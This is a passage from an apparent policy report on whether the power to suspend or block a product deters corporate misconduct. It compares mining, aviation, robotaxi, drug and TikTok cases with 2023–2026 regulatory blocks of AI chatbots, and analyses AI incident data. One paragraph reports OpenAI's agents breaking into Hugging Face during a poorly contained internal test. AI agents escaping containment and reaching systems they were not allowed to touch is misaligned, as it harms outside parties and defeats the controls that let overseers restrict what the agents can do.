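The US Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) also has a stronger power, which offers a test of whether the threat of closure itself deters misconduct. Since 1977 it has been able to declare that a mine has a "pattern of violations". If inspectors find another serious violation within 90 days of the notice, they must order people out of the affected area until the company fixes the violation, and they must do the same for each serious violation after that. According to MSHA, the notice stays in force until the mine has gone 90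 days without such an order.

In 32 years, the US Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) never successfully used its power to act against mines with a pattern of violations. It took nearly 13 years to write the rules for using that power, and then added limits that Congress had not required, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *In 32 Years MSHA Has Never Successfully Exercised Its Pattern of Violations* (2010). MSHA issued one notice, in 2008, but did not enforce it because a review commission had changed some of the underlying citations. In April 2010, an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia. A computer error had left that mine off MSHA's latest list of possible offenders.

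MSHA then began using the power, putting the first two mines under the full sanction in 2011, according to U.S. Department of Labor records. It also gave companies an online tool for checking their own records against its criteria each month. A mine meets one set of criteria if it receives at least 100 serious citations and 40 of the gravest kinds of citation or order within a year, so its managers can tell in advance when it is at risk of the sanction.

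By August 2015 MSHA had issued seven notices. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Recent Pattern of Violations reforms by MSHA led to significant improvements*, serious violations had fallen by 64 per cent at mines that received a notice or a warning of one, and the rate of injuries causing lost work had halved. The department later reported a wider improvement, with serious violations at the 200 worst mines falling by 54 per cent between 2010 and 2016.

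These figures probably overstate the power's effect. The department had no comparison group, and some mines with terrible records one year will improve the next whatever officials do. Mining was also shrinking. Claims Journal (2014) reports that the number of working coal mines fell from 1,944 in 2010 to 1,701 in 2013, and that the number of underground mines in eastern Kentucky fell by about half.

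Congress had also started using investors to put pressure on mining companies. From 2010, publicly traded companies had to list their serious safety citations in their financial reports. They also had to announce within four business days any "imminent danger" order, which clears a dangerous area at once. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared these companies' mines with mines that didn't have to report. Citations fell by 11 per cent and injuries by 13 per cent, even though the information was already on MSHA's website.

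After a company announced an imminent danger order or a similar notice, its share price fell by 0.41 per cent on average, and mutual funds reduced their holdings. The reporting rule also covered ordinary citations, so halts explain only part of the improvement. A similar rule would add little for AI stop orders, which are widely reported anyway. It could do more for the less publicized steps before a stop, such as a regulator's finding that a developer's tests were inadequate.

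The mining record supports a standing power to suspend operations under published, fault-based criteria, but only if officials use it. The power also depends on site inspections, which few AI regulators carry out. The US Mine Safety and Health Administration must inspect every underground mine four times a year. A frontier developer can also replace its best model in less time than it takes to establish a pattern of violations.

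### Licences and public contracts

The effect of suspending licences is easier to study among drivers than among companies. Wagenaar and Maldonado-Molina (2007) compared drunk-driving laws in 46 American states. Laws that suspended a licence immediately, before any conviction, reduced drinking drivers' involvement in fatal crashes by about 5 per cent. Suspensions that came only after conviction had no detectable effect. This supports quick suspension orders, but regulators have no test for a dangerous AI model as simple as a roadside breath test.

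Evidence on bans from public contracts is mostly anecdotal. In November 2012 the Environmental Protection Agency barred BP from new federal contracts, citing a lack of business integrity over the Deepwater Horizon disaster. BP kept its existing contracts, and the agency lifted the ban in March 2014 after the company accepted five years of outside checks on its ethics and safety. The ban gave officials bargaining power, but its effect on safety at BP and other oil companies is unknown because BP was also paying billions of dollars in fines and damages. American officials can similarly exclude drug companies from public health programmes.

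### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing had already been through a grounding before the 737 MAX's flight-control problem arose. In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the 787 for about three months after battery failures. Boeing therefore knew that the agency was able and willing to ground a new aircraft.

The 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about how MCAS worked, starting in 2016. As a result, the FAA left MCAS out of the training requirements for airline pilots. Boeing had a commercial reason to keep training short, since it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. A jury acquitted one of the two technical pilots of fraud in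 2022.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, an automated flight-control system, on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. The FAA told airlines how pilots should respond but let the aircraft keep flying. Its analysis that December estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the problem wasn't fixed. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and European regulators followed. The FAA did not ground it until 13 March.

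The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. Before an aircraft could fly again, the FAA required:

- new software that compares two sensors, activates only once per event and cannot overpower the pilots
- rerouted wiring in the tail controls
- a sensor test and a test flight for each aircraft
- revised emergency procedures and new training, including time in a simulator

The FAA lifted its order on 18 November 2020 but stopped letting Boeing certify newly built 737 MAXs itself. The crisis cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, and its chief executive lost his job. In January 2021 the company agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, to settle a criminal charge over the deception.

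Boeing's later conduct is discouraging. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 over Oregon. Investigators found that Boeing workers had removed the panel during a repair and put it back without four bolts, and that the company had no record of the work. An FAA audit then found many failures to follow manufacturing rules. In May 2024 the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken the 2021 settlement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. A judge dismissed the criminal case in November 2025 at the department's request.

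None of these failures involved MCAS, so the grounding did fix the flaw that caused the crashes. It apparently did much less to change how Boeing managed its factories. One company's history can't settle the question, because Boeing might have behaved worse without the grounding, and it also lost many experienced workers because of the pandemic. But Boeing had already incurred a very large S, and this did not prevent serious misconduct within three or four years.

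In the 2024 case, the FAA instead grounded about 170 aircraft for three weeks, then capped Boeing's 737 production at 38 a month until October 2025. Under the cap, airlines could keep flying the planes they had, but Boeing could not expand production until it satisfied the FAA about quality. An AI regulator could similarly leave a developer's current model in service but refuse to let the developer release the next one.

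A restriction of that kind may suit frontier AI better than a long grounding. Boeing sells the same aircraft model for decades, so a 20-month grounding is very costly. A developer that expects to replace its model within months loses much less from an order that doesn't also cover the successor.

### California's suspension of Cruise

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco under permits from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had already imposed a milder sanction in August 2023, making Cruise halve its fleet after a collision with a fire engine.

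On 2 October 2023 a driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise staff briefed the DMV the next day without mentioning the dragging. The DMV said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the rest from another agency. Cruise insisted it had shown the full video.

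Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the briefings. The firm said staff had decided to let the video "speak for itself" and had tried to play all of it to regulators, sometimes over a poor connection. The firm blamed bad leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators but did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. But Cruise later admitted that it had given federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging.

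The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, and in November it recalled the software in 950 cars. Its chief executive resigned that month, and in December the company dismissed nine other executives and cut about a quarter of its staff.

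Cruise resumed supervised testing in other states in 2024 but never again carried passengers without a driver. That December, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business after spending more than $10 billion on it. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. Cruise had been losing money heavily before the crash, so the suspension was only one cause of its failure.

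The fines were trivial compared with the loss of Cruise's permits. Cruise paid $112,500 to California's utilities regulator, $1.5 million to the federal road-safety agency and $500,000 to settle the criminal case, or about $2.1 million in total. Almost all of the deterrent therefore came from the threat of losing the permits, yet that threat did not make Cruise candid. Cruise had good reason to think the DMV would act, because the agency had cut its fleet only weeks earlier. Staff may have believed that the other driver was to blame and that they had little to confess.

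Cruise's main rival, Waymo, offers a rare chance to look for general deterrence. California stopped only Cruise, the company at fault, so Waymo, which had a better record, kept its permits and gained from the decision. In February 2024 Waymo issued its first recall, after two of its cars hit the same towed truck in Phoenix. It may have wanted to look more open than Cruise, but it also had a fault to fix and a reputation to protect.

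Cruise was much easier to stop than a frontier developer would be. It depended on permits for a single service, its parent company could survive without it, and its passengers could take an ordinary taxi. California also had a specific crash to investigate, and another agency had the information that Cruise left out. An AI regulator that depends on a developer's own account of an incident might never learn that the account was incomplete.

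## What AI developers did after suspensions and blocks

When officials have suspended or blocked an AI product, the developer has usually fixed at least part of what they objected to. This shows that a stop order can get results, but obeying a demand or repairing one flaw is not in itself a lasting change in conduct. The table lists the main cases apart from the June 2026 order against Anthropic.

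| Product and place | Official action | Length | What the developer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | Emergency ban on using Italians' data | About four weeks | Privacy notices, opt-out forms, an age question |
| DeepSeek, South Korea, 2025 | Recommended halt to new downloads | About ten weeks | Privacy policy, opt-out, one data transfer |
| Grok, Indonesia, 2026 | Temporary block | About three weeks | Limits on editing images of real people |
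| Grok, Malaysia, 2026 | Temporary block | 12 days | The same |
| GPT-5.6, United States, 2026 | Request to limit the release | About two weeks | Release schedule |

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details. Ten days later Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, used an emergency power under EU privacy law to bar OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI cut off access from Italy. The Garante also said OpenAI had not told people that it trained its models on their data, had shown no legal basis for doing so, and did not check users' ages.

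The Garante set out its conditions for lifting the ban in a notice of 12 April, *ChatGPT* (Garante Privacy, 2023). OpenAI had until the end of the month to explain how it used personal data, let people object to that use, offer a way to correct or delete false information about them, and ask users their age. ChatGPT returned on 28 April. The Italian news agency ANSA (2023) reported that some of the changes also applied to people elsewhere in Europe, and a few to people outside it.

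OpenAI's fixes were uneven. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the authority's later decision to fine OpenAI, describes the new age check as a request for a date of birth, which a 12-year-old could get past by lying. OpenAI was still researching how to correct false statements about people, and in November 2024 the Garante considered that problem far from solved.

OpenAI was also less careful about the conditions that fell due after ChatGPT was back. By 15 May it had to agree on an information campaign with the Garante and run it on television, radio, newspapers and the internet. It instead arranged a newspaper interview with its technology chief, notices in two newspapers and a page on its website, without the Garante's agreement. OpenAI blamed the short deadline and its small staff, and said it might have misread the order. It also had to introduce proper age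 verification by 30 September, but on 29 September it named a contractor and described the checks it intended to introduce.

A regulator that restores a whole service in one step gives up most of its bargaining power over conditions the developer has not yet met. The Garante could have kept a milder restriction, such as a ban on new Italian accounts, until OpenAI met the last condition.

### The fine and the court

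In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for the original violations, the inadequate campaign and a failure to report the leak to the Garante. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU base in February 2024, and the judge held that the Garante should then have handed the case to Ireland. The judge ruled only on jurisdiction and did not examine OpenAI's nine other objections, so the court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law, although Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the ruling as overturning the substance of the Garante's decision.

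The block led OpenAI to change its product within a month. The fine came 19 months after the block and was later overturned. A developer weighing a similar breach would probably see losing Italian customers for a few weeks as the main consequence. The judge noted that any national regulator can still take provisional measures in an emergency, so a country that can no longer fine a developer may still be able to block it.

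### What Italian users did

The block also let economists measure the effect of a country suddenly losing a chatbot. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) initially estimated that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days. They measured output as the chance that a programmer with a listed employer or other organisation would release a finished version of some software on GitHub, a code-sharing site. These programmers' total activity on the site did not change detectably.

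A larger study, Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), has since replaced that paper. It compared GitHub users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain, more than 36,000 in all, over four working days before the block and four after. It found no significant overall effect on output. Less experienced users were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the block, and experienced users resolved slightly fewer reported problems. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that the ChatGPT of 2023 often gave beginners code with faults they couldn't recognise.

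*Beyond Code* (2025) instead estimates that productivity in Italy fell by 8.7 per cent in the first week. The two studies measure output differently, and neither provides much evidence about 2026, when programmers rely on AI far more heavily. Other AI tools, including GitHub's coding assistant, also stayed available in Italy throughout.

The studies agree more on circumvention. During the block, Italians searched much more for VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, and *Beyond Code* found that these searches returned to normal once the block ended. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found a jump in the use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Searches don't show how many people got past the block, and many employers forbid these tools. But a developer loses less from a national block if its customers can get round it, which lowers S.

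### Whether other developers learned from Italy

OpenAI itself had a warning in February 2023, when the Garante blocked Replika, a companion chatbot, partly for not checking users' ages. OpenAI kept offering ChatGPT in Italy without an age check until the Garante acted against it too, though it had only two months to react. OpenAI later said it had never planned to run a major consumer service, and a penalty won't deter a company that doesn't think the rule applies to it.

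Google was more cautious, keeping its chatbot Bard out of the EU until July 2023 and adding privacy controls before launching there. The Italian block may have encouraged this, but Google was also at least partly responding to a direct demand from Ireland's regulator, which had complained that Google had told it too little before a planned launch in June.

General deterrence failed more clearly with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. When its chatbot became popular in January 2025, the Garante asked what personal data the company collected and on what legal basis. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante ordered a block within days. The ChatGPT case was widely known by then, but DeepSeek had apparently not prepared for the same questions.

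### South Korea and DeepSeek

DeepSeek cooperated more in South Korea. On 15 February 2025 it stopped new downloads of its app after the Personal Information Protection Commission, the country's privacy regulator, recommended it. DeepSeek acknowledged that it had paid too little attention to Korean law. People who already had the app could keep using it, and anyone could still use the website.

The commission then found that DeepSeek had sent users' data without their consent to companies in China and the United States. The data included the text they typed, which went to a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance, TikTok's owner. DeepSeek stopped sending that text in April, let users keep their data out of training, and revised its privacy policy. Downloads resumed on 28 April.

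The commission obtained these changes with a mild measure that did not affect existing users. The changes concerned privacy, and anyone could still download the weights of DeepSeek's main models. DeepSeek responded differently to the Italian and Korean regulators, which suggests that a developer's response depends partly on whether it accepts the regulator's authority and wants access to the market. There is no clear evidence that the halt led rival developers to change how they handled Korean users' data.

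### The blocks on Grok

In early January 2026 people were using Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real women and children. On 9 January the company limited image generation on the social network X to paying users. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day, Malaysia blocked it on 11 January, and later that month the Philippines blocked it for several days. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users.

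The sequence suggests that the blocks worked, but they were only part of the pressure on xAI. Britain's media regulator opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced one on 14 January. Both authorities oversee larger markets, so xAI might have made the same change without any block.

The fix was also incomplete. Reuters reporters who tested Grok after the announcement could still get it to make sexualised images of people, even after telling it that the people had not consented. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January. Indonesia did so on 1 February and warned that it could block Grok again.

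Reuters found that rival chatbots refused the same requests. Their developers had apparently already prevented this kind of misuse, so the blocks could hardly have improved their behaviour on it. A fairer test of general deterrence would use companies whose products had the same fault when Indonesia acted.

### Conduct after June 2026

Two weeks after the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It released the model generally on 9 July. Perez traces the government's influence to voluntary agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. Those agreements did not let officials forbid a release. OpenAI complied despite its objections, perhaps because it had just seen the government force two of Anthropic's models out of service.

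If so, the threat affected when OpenAI released a product, but it did not prevent a serious failure inside the company. On 21 July, 12 days after the general release, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test. The company had run that test with reduced safeguards and inadequate precautions for containing the agents. Officials had asked OpenAI to delay a release because they worried about what customers might do with the model. A developer could fully comply with that request without improving how it isolated its own tests.

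The threat may have had some effect despite the break-in. OpenAI might have been even less careful without the threat, and six weeks is little time to rebuild a testing system. But anyone who cites the delayed release as evidence of deterrence should also consider the break-in as evidence against it.

Some later promises go beyond repairing one flaw and could amount to a lasting change. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its models, and OpenAI promised to isolate its tests better. In September Amodei also proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Altman committed OpenAI to the arrangement the same day, according to Perez. The developers made these commitments after a summer of incidents, lawsuits and public pressure, so they can't be attributed to the June order alone. It will take several more releases to see whether developers keep these promises when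 doing so would mean losing a lead over their rivals.

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

To look for a broader pattern beyond these famous cases, Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms that a non-profit maintains. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop the coding rules. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently classified the other 1,400, and Perez resolved their disagreements under a procedure fixed in advance. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

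In 972 of these, or about 80 per cent, nobody and nothing stopped the system. The other 241 stops came from several sources:

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private organisation's decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 | 32% |
| A regulator or other government body | 58 | 24% |
| A court | 41 | 17% |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| An automatic cutoff inside the system | 32 | 13% |

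The 80 per cent figure depends on what counts as a stop. A shopping centre in California withdrew its security robots within days of one hitting a small child, but Perez does not count this as a stop because the harm was already over. Perez does count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. The difference between the two cases is hard to see, although Perez reports that deciding the contested cases the other way would raise the share without a stop to about 86 per cent.

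Perez also asked what could have stopped the 972 systems that kept running. In 340 cases, somebody had the means to stop the system and did not use them. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend, is an example of missing authority. Critics documented its errors and racial bias, but no institution had the job of suspending it.

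The pattern reverses for agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision. Of the 35 such cases where something was missing, 30 lacked the technology and five lacked the authority. This may not weaken the case for new legal powers over AI agents, because 23 of the 30 involved vehicles or robots and six involved software agents. A self-driving car that doesn't recognise an obstacle needs better sensors or software, but it is unclear whether the same is true of an agent running on a developer's servers.

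Agentic systems were also stopped more often, in 32 per cent of incidents compared with 18 per cent for ordinary tools. Perez treats this result cautiously because the two models often classified a system's autonomy differently.

### How far to trust the incident data

Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed on what had stopped a system in about 80 per cent of incidents, and on whether a stop was feasible in about 60 per cent. Perez also rechecked 24 incidents on which the models agreed, chosen from the harder and more serious cases, and corrected five. The error rate across all incidents is probably lower, but the sample can't show by how much.

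The figure of 506 is the least reliable. Perez has no measure of how often the models' classifications matched on whether authority or technology was missing. Under the coding rules, deepfakes and similar content also counted as a legal gap, because victims mainly lacked a remedy they could enforce across borders. Another researcher could reasonably classify many of these cases as technical, because no technology can reliably screen out such content in advance. The database also over-represents harms that reach the news and is unlikely to include cases where stopping a system quietly prevented harm.

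These data are a poor basis for estimating q, the chance that an authority acts. Regulators and courts stopped the system in 99 of the 1,213 incidents, or about 8 per cent, but many of the incidents were small, involved no misconduct by a developer, or happened where no official had the power to act. Officials would surely be more willing to act against a frontier model that had caused serious harm. Using 8 per cent for q, with the earlier figures of a 0.3 chance of detection and a $1 billion stop, would give an expected sanction of only about $24 million, which is probably too low.

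The main limitation of the data is that they count stops and do not measure deterrence. If a developer fixes a dangerous fault because it fears an order, there may be no incident to record and no system to stop. A low number of stops could therefore mean that officials lack the power to stop systems or that the threat of that power works well. Perez's finding that authority is often missing makes the first explanation more plausible for many harms, but it doesn't show how developers would behave if officials had that authority.

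### The comparison that would isolate deterrence

A proper test would compare developers who become subject to a power to suspend or withdraw their systems with similar developers who do not, before and after the power takes effect. Auditors would have to check both groups in the same way, whether or not anything had gone wrong. Suppose random audits found that developers in the first group went from skipping 30 per cent of their promised safety tests to skipping 15 per cent, while those in the second went from 30 to 25 per cent. The second group's 5-point fall must have had other causes, so the power itself would have reduced the share of skipped tests by about 10 percentage points.

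The cases so far don't show whether suspensions and blocks made developers more careful in general. Officials acted against companies that were already in trouble and were likely to improve anyway because of bad publicity or pressure from other regulators. Officials then mostly checked the changes they had demanded, which can show that a company fixed those problems but not that it took more care elsewhere. There is also no good comparison group, because the leading developers sell their models worldwide and all learn of each order at the same time.

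The small number of frontier developers makes it harder to tell whether a power to suspend or withdraw systems deters misconduct. Suppose there are six developers, and each has a 20 per cent chance of a serious breach in a given year. The chance of a year with no serious breaches would be about 26 per cent. If a new power halved each developer's risk, that chance would rise to only about 53 per cent, so a single year without a breach would be weak evidence that the power worked.

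A legal threshold could help researchers measure deterrence, as it did in Johnson's study of workplace-safety press releases. If the AI Kill Switch Act became law, researchers could compare firms just above and just below its revenue threshold. But they would need many firms near it, and those firms might behave differently from the largest developers. Regular audits of whether developers keep their safety promises would be more informative, because they would reveal many small breaches as well as rare disasters. The audits would have to begin before a new power took effect to show what it had changed.

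## Would a government stop a system that people depend on?

Officials can switch off an obscure chatbot without much harm to anyone but its developer. If hospitals, banks and software companies use a model all day, switching it off hurts them too, and the developer knows that officials will hesitate.

### How dependence changes the threat

Dependence is the loss that customers, public services or the developer would suffer if a system became unavailable. As dependence grows, the developer's loss from a stop (S) rises, but the chance that the authority orders one (q) falls. Whether the expected sanction, p × q × S, rises or falls depends on which changes faster.

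In this invented example, each of three developers has a 0.3 chance of detection.

| Developer | Chance that the authority acts (q) | Cost of a stop (S) | Expected sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.9 | $0.2 billion | $54 million |
| Middling | 0.6 | $1 billion | $180 million |
| Dominant | 0.05 | $5 billion | $75 million |

The middling developer's S is five times the small one's, and its q is only a third lower, so its expected sanction is more than three times as large. The dominant developer's S is five times the middling one's, but its q is only a twelfth as large, so its expected sanction is less than half the middling one's. If officials were less reluctant and would act against the dominant developer one time in five, its expected sanction would be $300 million, the highest of the three.

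The gain from misconduct probably also grows with a developer's size. Suppose each developer could gain a tenth of what a stop would cost it, which is $20 million for the small developer, $100 million for the medium-sized one and $500 million for the dominant one. The threat of a stop would then deter the first two, but it would be $425 million too small to deter the dominant developer, whose misconduct could hurt the most people.

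Officials who hesitate may be behaving sensibly. An authority that weighs the consequences will stop a model only if it expects to prevent more harm than it causes. If a week without the model would cost the public $100 million, a fairly modest danger justifies a stop. If it would cost $20 billion, officials will tolerate any expected harm smaller than that. They would still stop a model that was about to cause a catastrophe. Dependence therefore weakens deterrence more than containment, because a developer that skips a promised test when no disaster is in sight has little reason to fear a suspension.

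### Pfizer and the subsidiary that sold nothing

American health officials have faced this problem with drug companies. If a company is convicted of defrauding Medicare or Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans, officials must exclude it from selling to those programmes, so on paper q after a conviction is 1. Lewis Morris, then chief counsel to the health department's inspector general, told Pharmaceutical Executive that exclusion would probably be a "back-breaker" for any company.

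In 2009 Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion over illegal marketing, then the largest health-care fraud settlement in American history. According to the Justice Department, it had promoted Bextra, an anti-inflammatory drug, for uses and doses that regulators had refused to approve because of safety concerns. But the company that pleaded guilty was a subsidiary, Pharmacia & Upjohn Company Inc. *Feds to Expand Use of Debarment in Health Care Sector* (Reisinger, 2011) reports that officials excluded only the subsidiary, which did no business with the federal government.

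Prosecutors had thought that excluding Pfizer itself would probably destroy it. Patients in the public programmes would have lost access to its drugs, and employees uninvolved in the fraud would have lost their jobs. *The Short Arm of the Law*, a post by mindbrane on the news site Slashdot, quotes this account from a CNN investigation and adds that the excluded subsidiary had never sold a pill. Pfizer paid the equivalent of about 17 days of its sales that year.

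Pfizer's record suggests that the threat of exclusion did not deter it. One of the prosecutors said that Pfizer was breaking the marketing laws in its own operations while it was in his office settling similar allegations against Warner-Lambert, which it had just bought.

Even so, the threat of exclusion had some effect. Girard (2009), in *Punishing Pharmaceutical Companies for Unlawful Promotion of Approved Drugs*, argues that drug companies settle largely to avoid it, which lets prosecutors collect huge sums without testing their legal theories in court. A threat can produce settlements without preventing fraud, because a company considering fraud discounts the punishment by the chance of detection. Once prosecutors have the evidence, that discount disappears, and it is worth paying to remove even a small risk of ruin. For the dominant developer in the table, the threat is worth $75 million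 before the misconduct and $250 million after officials have found it. Anthropic made its June 2026 concessions at this later stage, with its models already switched off, so they are a poor measure of how much the threat would have deterred misconduct beforehand.

Morris's solution was to exclude executives. In March 2011 he told a House subcommittee that some executives might think fraud was worth the risk as long as the profits exceeded the fines (House Ways and Means Committee hearing record, 2017). His office would therefore presume in favour of excluding any executive who knew, or should have known, of a company's crimes. It had already excluded three executives of Purdue Frederick, which made the painkiller OxyContin, and barred a former chairman of KV Pharmaceutical for 20 years.

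Patients don't lose a medicine when a company replaces an executive, so officials need not become more reluctant to use this sanction as the company grows. An AI version would bar the responsible manager from working for any frontier developer and leave the model running. This would require a new law. The "should have known" standard could also be harsh on a manager whose staff had concealed a problem. But a ban on the manager is one of the few sanctions whose q doesn't depend much on how many people use the product.

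### The TikTok law

In 2024 Congress voted to ban TikTok, the video app, unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, sold the American business. The law was about foreign ownership, not misconduct, but it tested whether a government would cut off a service that much of the public used. App stores and hosting companies that kept serving TikTok risked a penalty of up to $5,000 per user, which could reach $850 billion for its 170 million American users.

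The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, so its legal basis was secure. It took effect on 19 January. TikTok went offline for a few hours, and Apple and Google removed it from their app stores. The next day, President Trump took office and told the Attorney General not to enforce the law for 75 days. His order, published in the Federal Register as *Application of Protecting Americans From Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act to TikTok* (2025), lists "avoiding an abrupt shutdown of a communications platform used by millions of Americans" as one of its aims.

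Trump postponed enforcement again in April, June and September, according to the House Republican Policy Committee. Center for American Progress' *The TikTok Deal Leaves Many Questions Unanswered* (2026) counts five orders delaying enforcement and calls the delays illegal. The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days, but only if a sale was well advanced, which Trump never certified. The Justice Department also sent companies letters promising not to prosecute them if they restored the app. Apple and Google put it back in their stores in February 2025. The possible penalty had not changed, but the companies now had good reason to think that q was zero.

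ByteDance did eventually sell, and Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) reports that the deal closed on 22 January 2026, a year after the law took effect and one day before the last delay ran out. Oracle and two investment firms together own 45 per cent of the new company, while ByteDance keeps almost 20 per cent and licenses its recommendation algorithm to it. The threat of a ban probably contributed to the sale, because ByteDance had resisted selling since 2020. But the Center for American Progress doubts that the deal meets the law's terms, because ByteDance's own companies will still run TikTok's American advertising and online shopping.

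The delays had other causes besides TikTok's popularity. Trump had promised to save the app after winning the 2024 election, and the Center for American Progress points out that one of his supporters gained from the sale. Similar motives could affect decisions under a law on AI. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security "may" order action after an incident, but nobody could force the Secretary to do so. Courts can do very little when officials decide not to issue an order, though they can protect a developer from an unjustified one.

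### What users lost in June 2026

The June 2026 order is good evidence that officials will stop a prominent new model, since they were evidently willing to let customers lose one of the world's most capable models. It is much weaker evidence that they would stop a model that businesses had used for a year. Fable 5 had been public for only about three days, as Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable* points out, and Anthropic's older models kept running. Few customers had had time to build anything important on Fable 5.

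The timing also gives developers a bad incentive. If officials become more reluctant to stop a system each month, a developer that knows about a fault is less likely to face a stop once customers have moved their work to the new model. It might offer discounts to speed up the move, or retire the previous version early. An authority could respond by doing most of its checking before a launch or in the first few weeks after it, when a stop would disrupt fewer people.

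Some customers did complain of serious losses. Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. In its complaint, Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion also said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called "integral" to building and running its platform.

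It is hard to see how a three-day-old model could have become essential to a company's survival. Legion also had a reason to use strong language, since a plaintiff normally has to show irreparable harm to get an emergency injunction. Its better argument was that AI advances too quickly for a company to recover the ground it loses to competitors during a suspension. Competitors using Fable 5 were affected too, but those using OpenAI's or Google's models were not. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from the law firm that represented Legion. No court assessed the losses Legion claimed.

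Other losses were smaller or harder to measure. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while evaluating them, so an order meant to reduce a security risk interrupted research into such risks. Anthropic gave partial refunds to customers who had upgraded after 9 June and cancelled by a deadline, according to Happy Mag's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown sparks backlash just four days after launch*.

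Foreign governments took the order as a sign that American AI could disappear without notice. In *Anthropic incident leaves confusion about Trump administration's AI regulation*, Shivaram reported for the American broadcaster NPR that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called the order a warning about relying too heavily on certain models. The law firm Baker McKenzie noted calls in Europe for the region to urgently develop its own AI.

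Officials answer mainly to their own public, so q depends partly on where a model's users are. American officials face little political backlash when a Canadian company loses a tool. Foreign sales therefore raise S for an American developer but may do little to make American officials more reluctant to act. If the European Commission ordered the withdrawal of an American model, however, Europeans would lose it and have few local alternatives, so their dependence on the model lowers q for the Commission.

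Officials also let some users back sooner than others. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the first to regain Mythos 5 were roughly 100 American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories. They add that officials initially told reporters Anthropic would have to guarantee that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of its frontier models. Security experts doubted that any developer could promise this. Officials agreed to much easier terms after two weeks of negotiation, but they have not explained how much users' complaints influenced those terms.

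### Why customers can't simply switch

A company that builds software on a model refines the model's instructions by trial and error until it gives usable answers nearly every time. The company then connects the model to its databases, writes tests and trains its staff. Another model may be just as capable but respond poorly to the same instructions, or return answers in a format that the company's software can't handle. The company has to repeat much of the tuning and testing before it can trust the replacement. In a field such as medicine, it may also need new approval.

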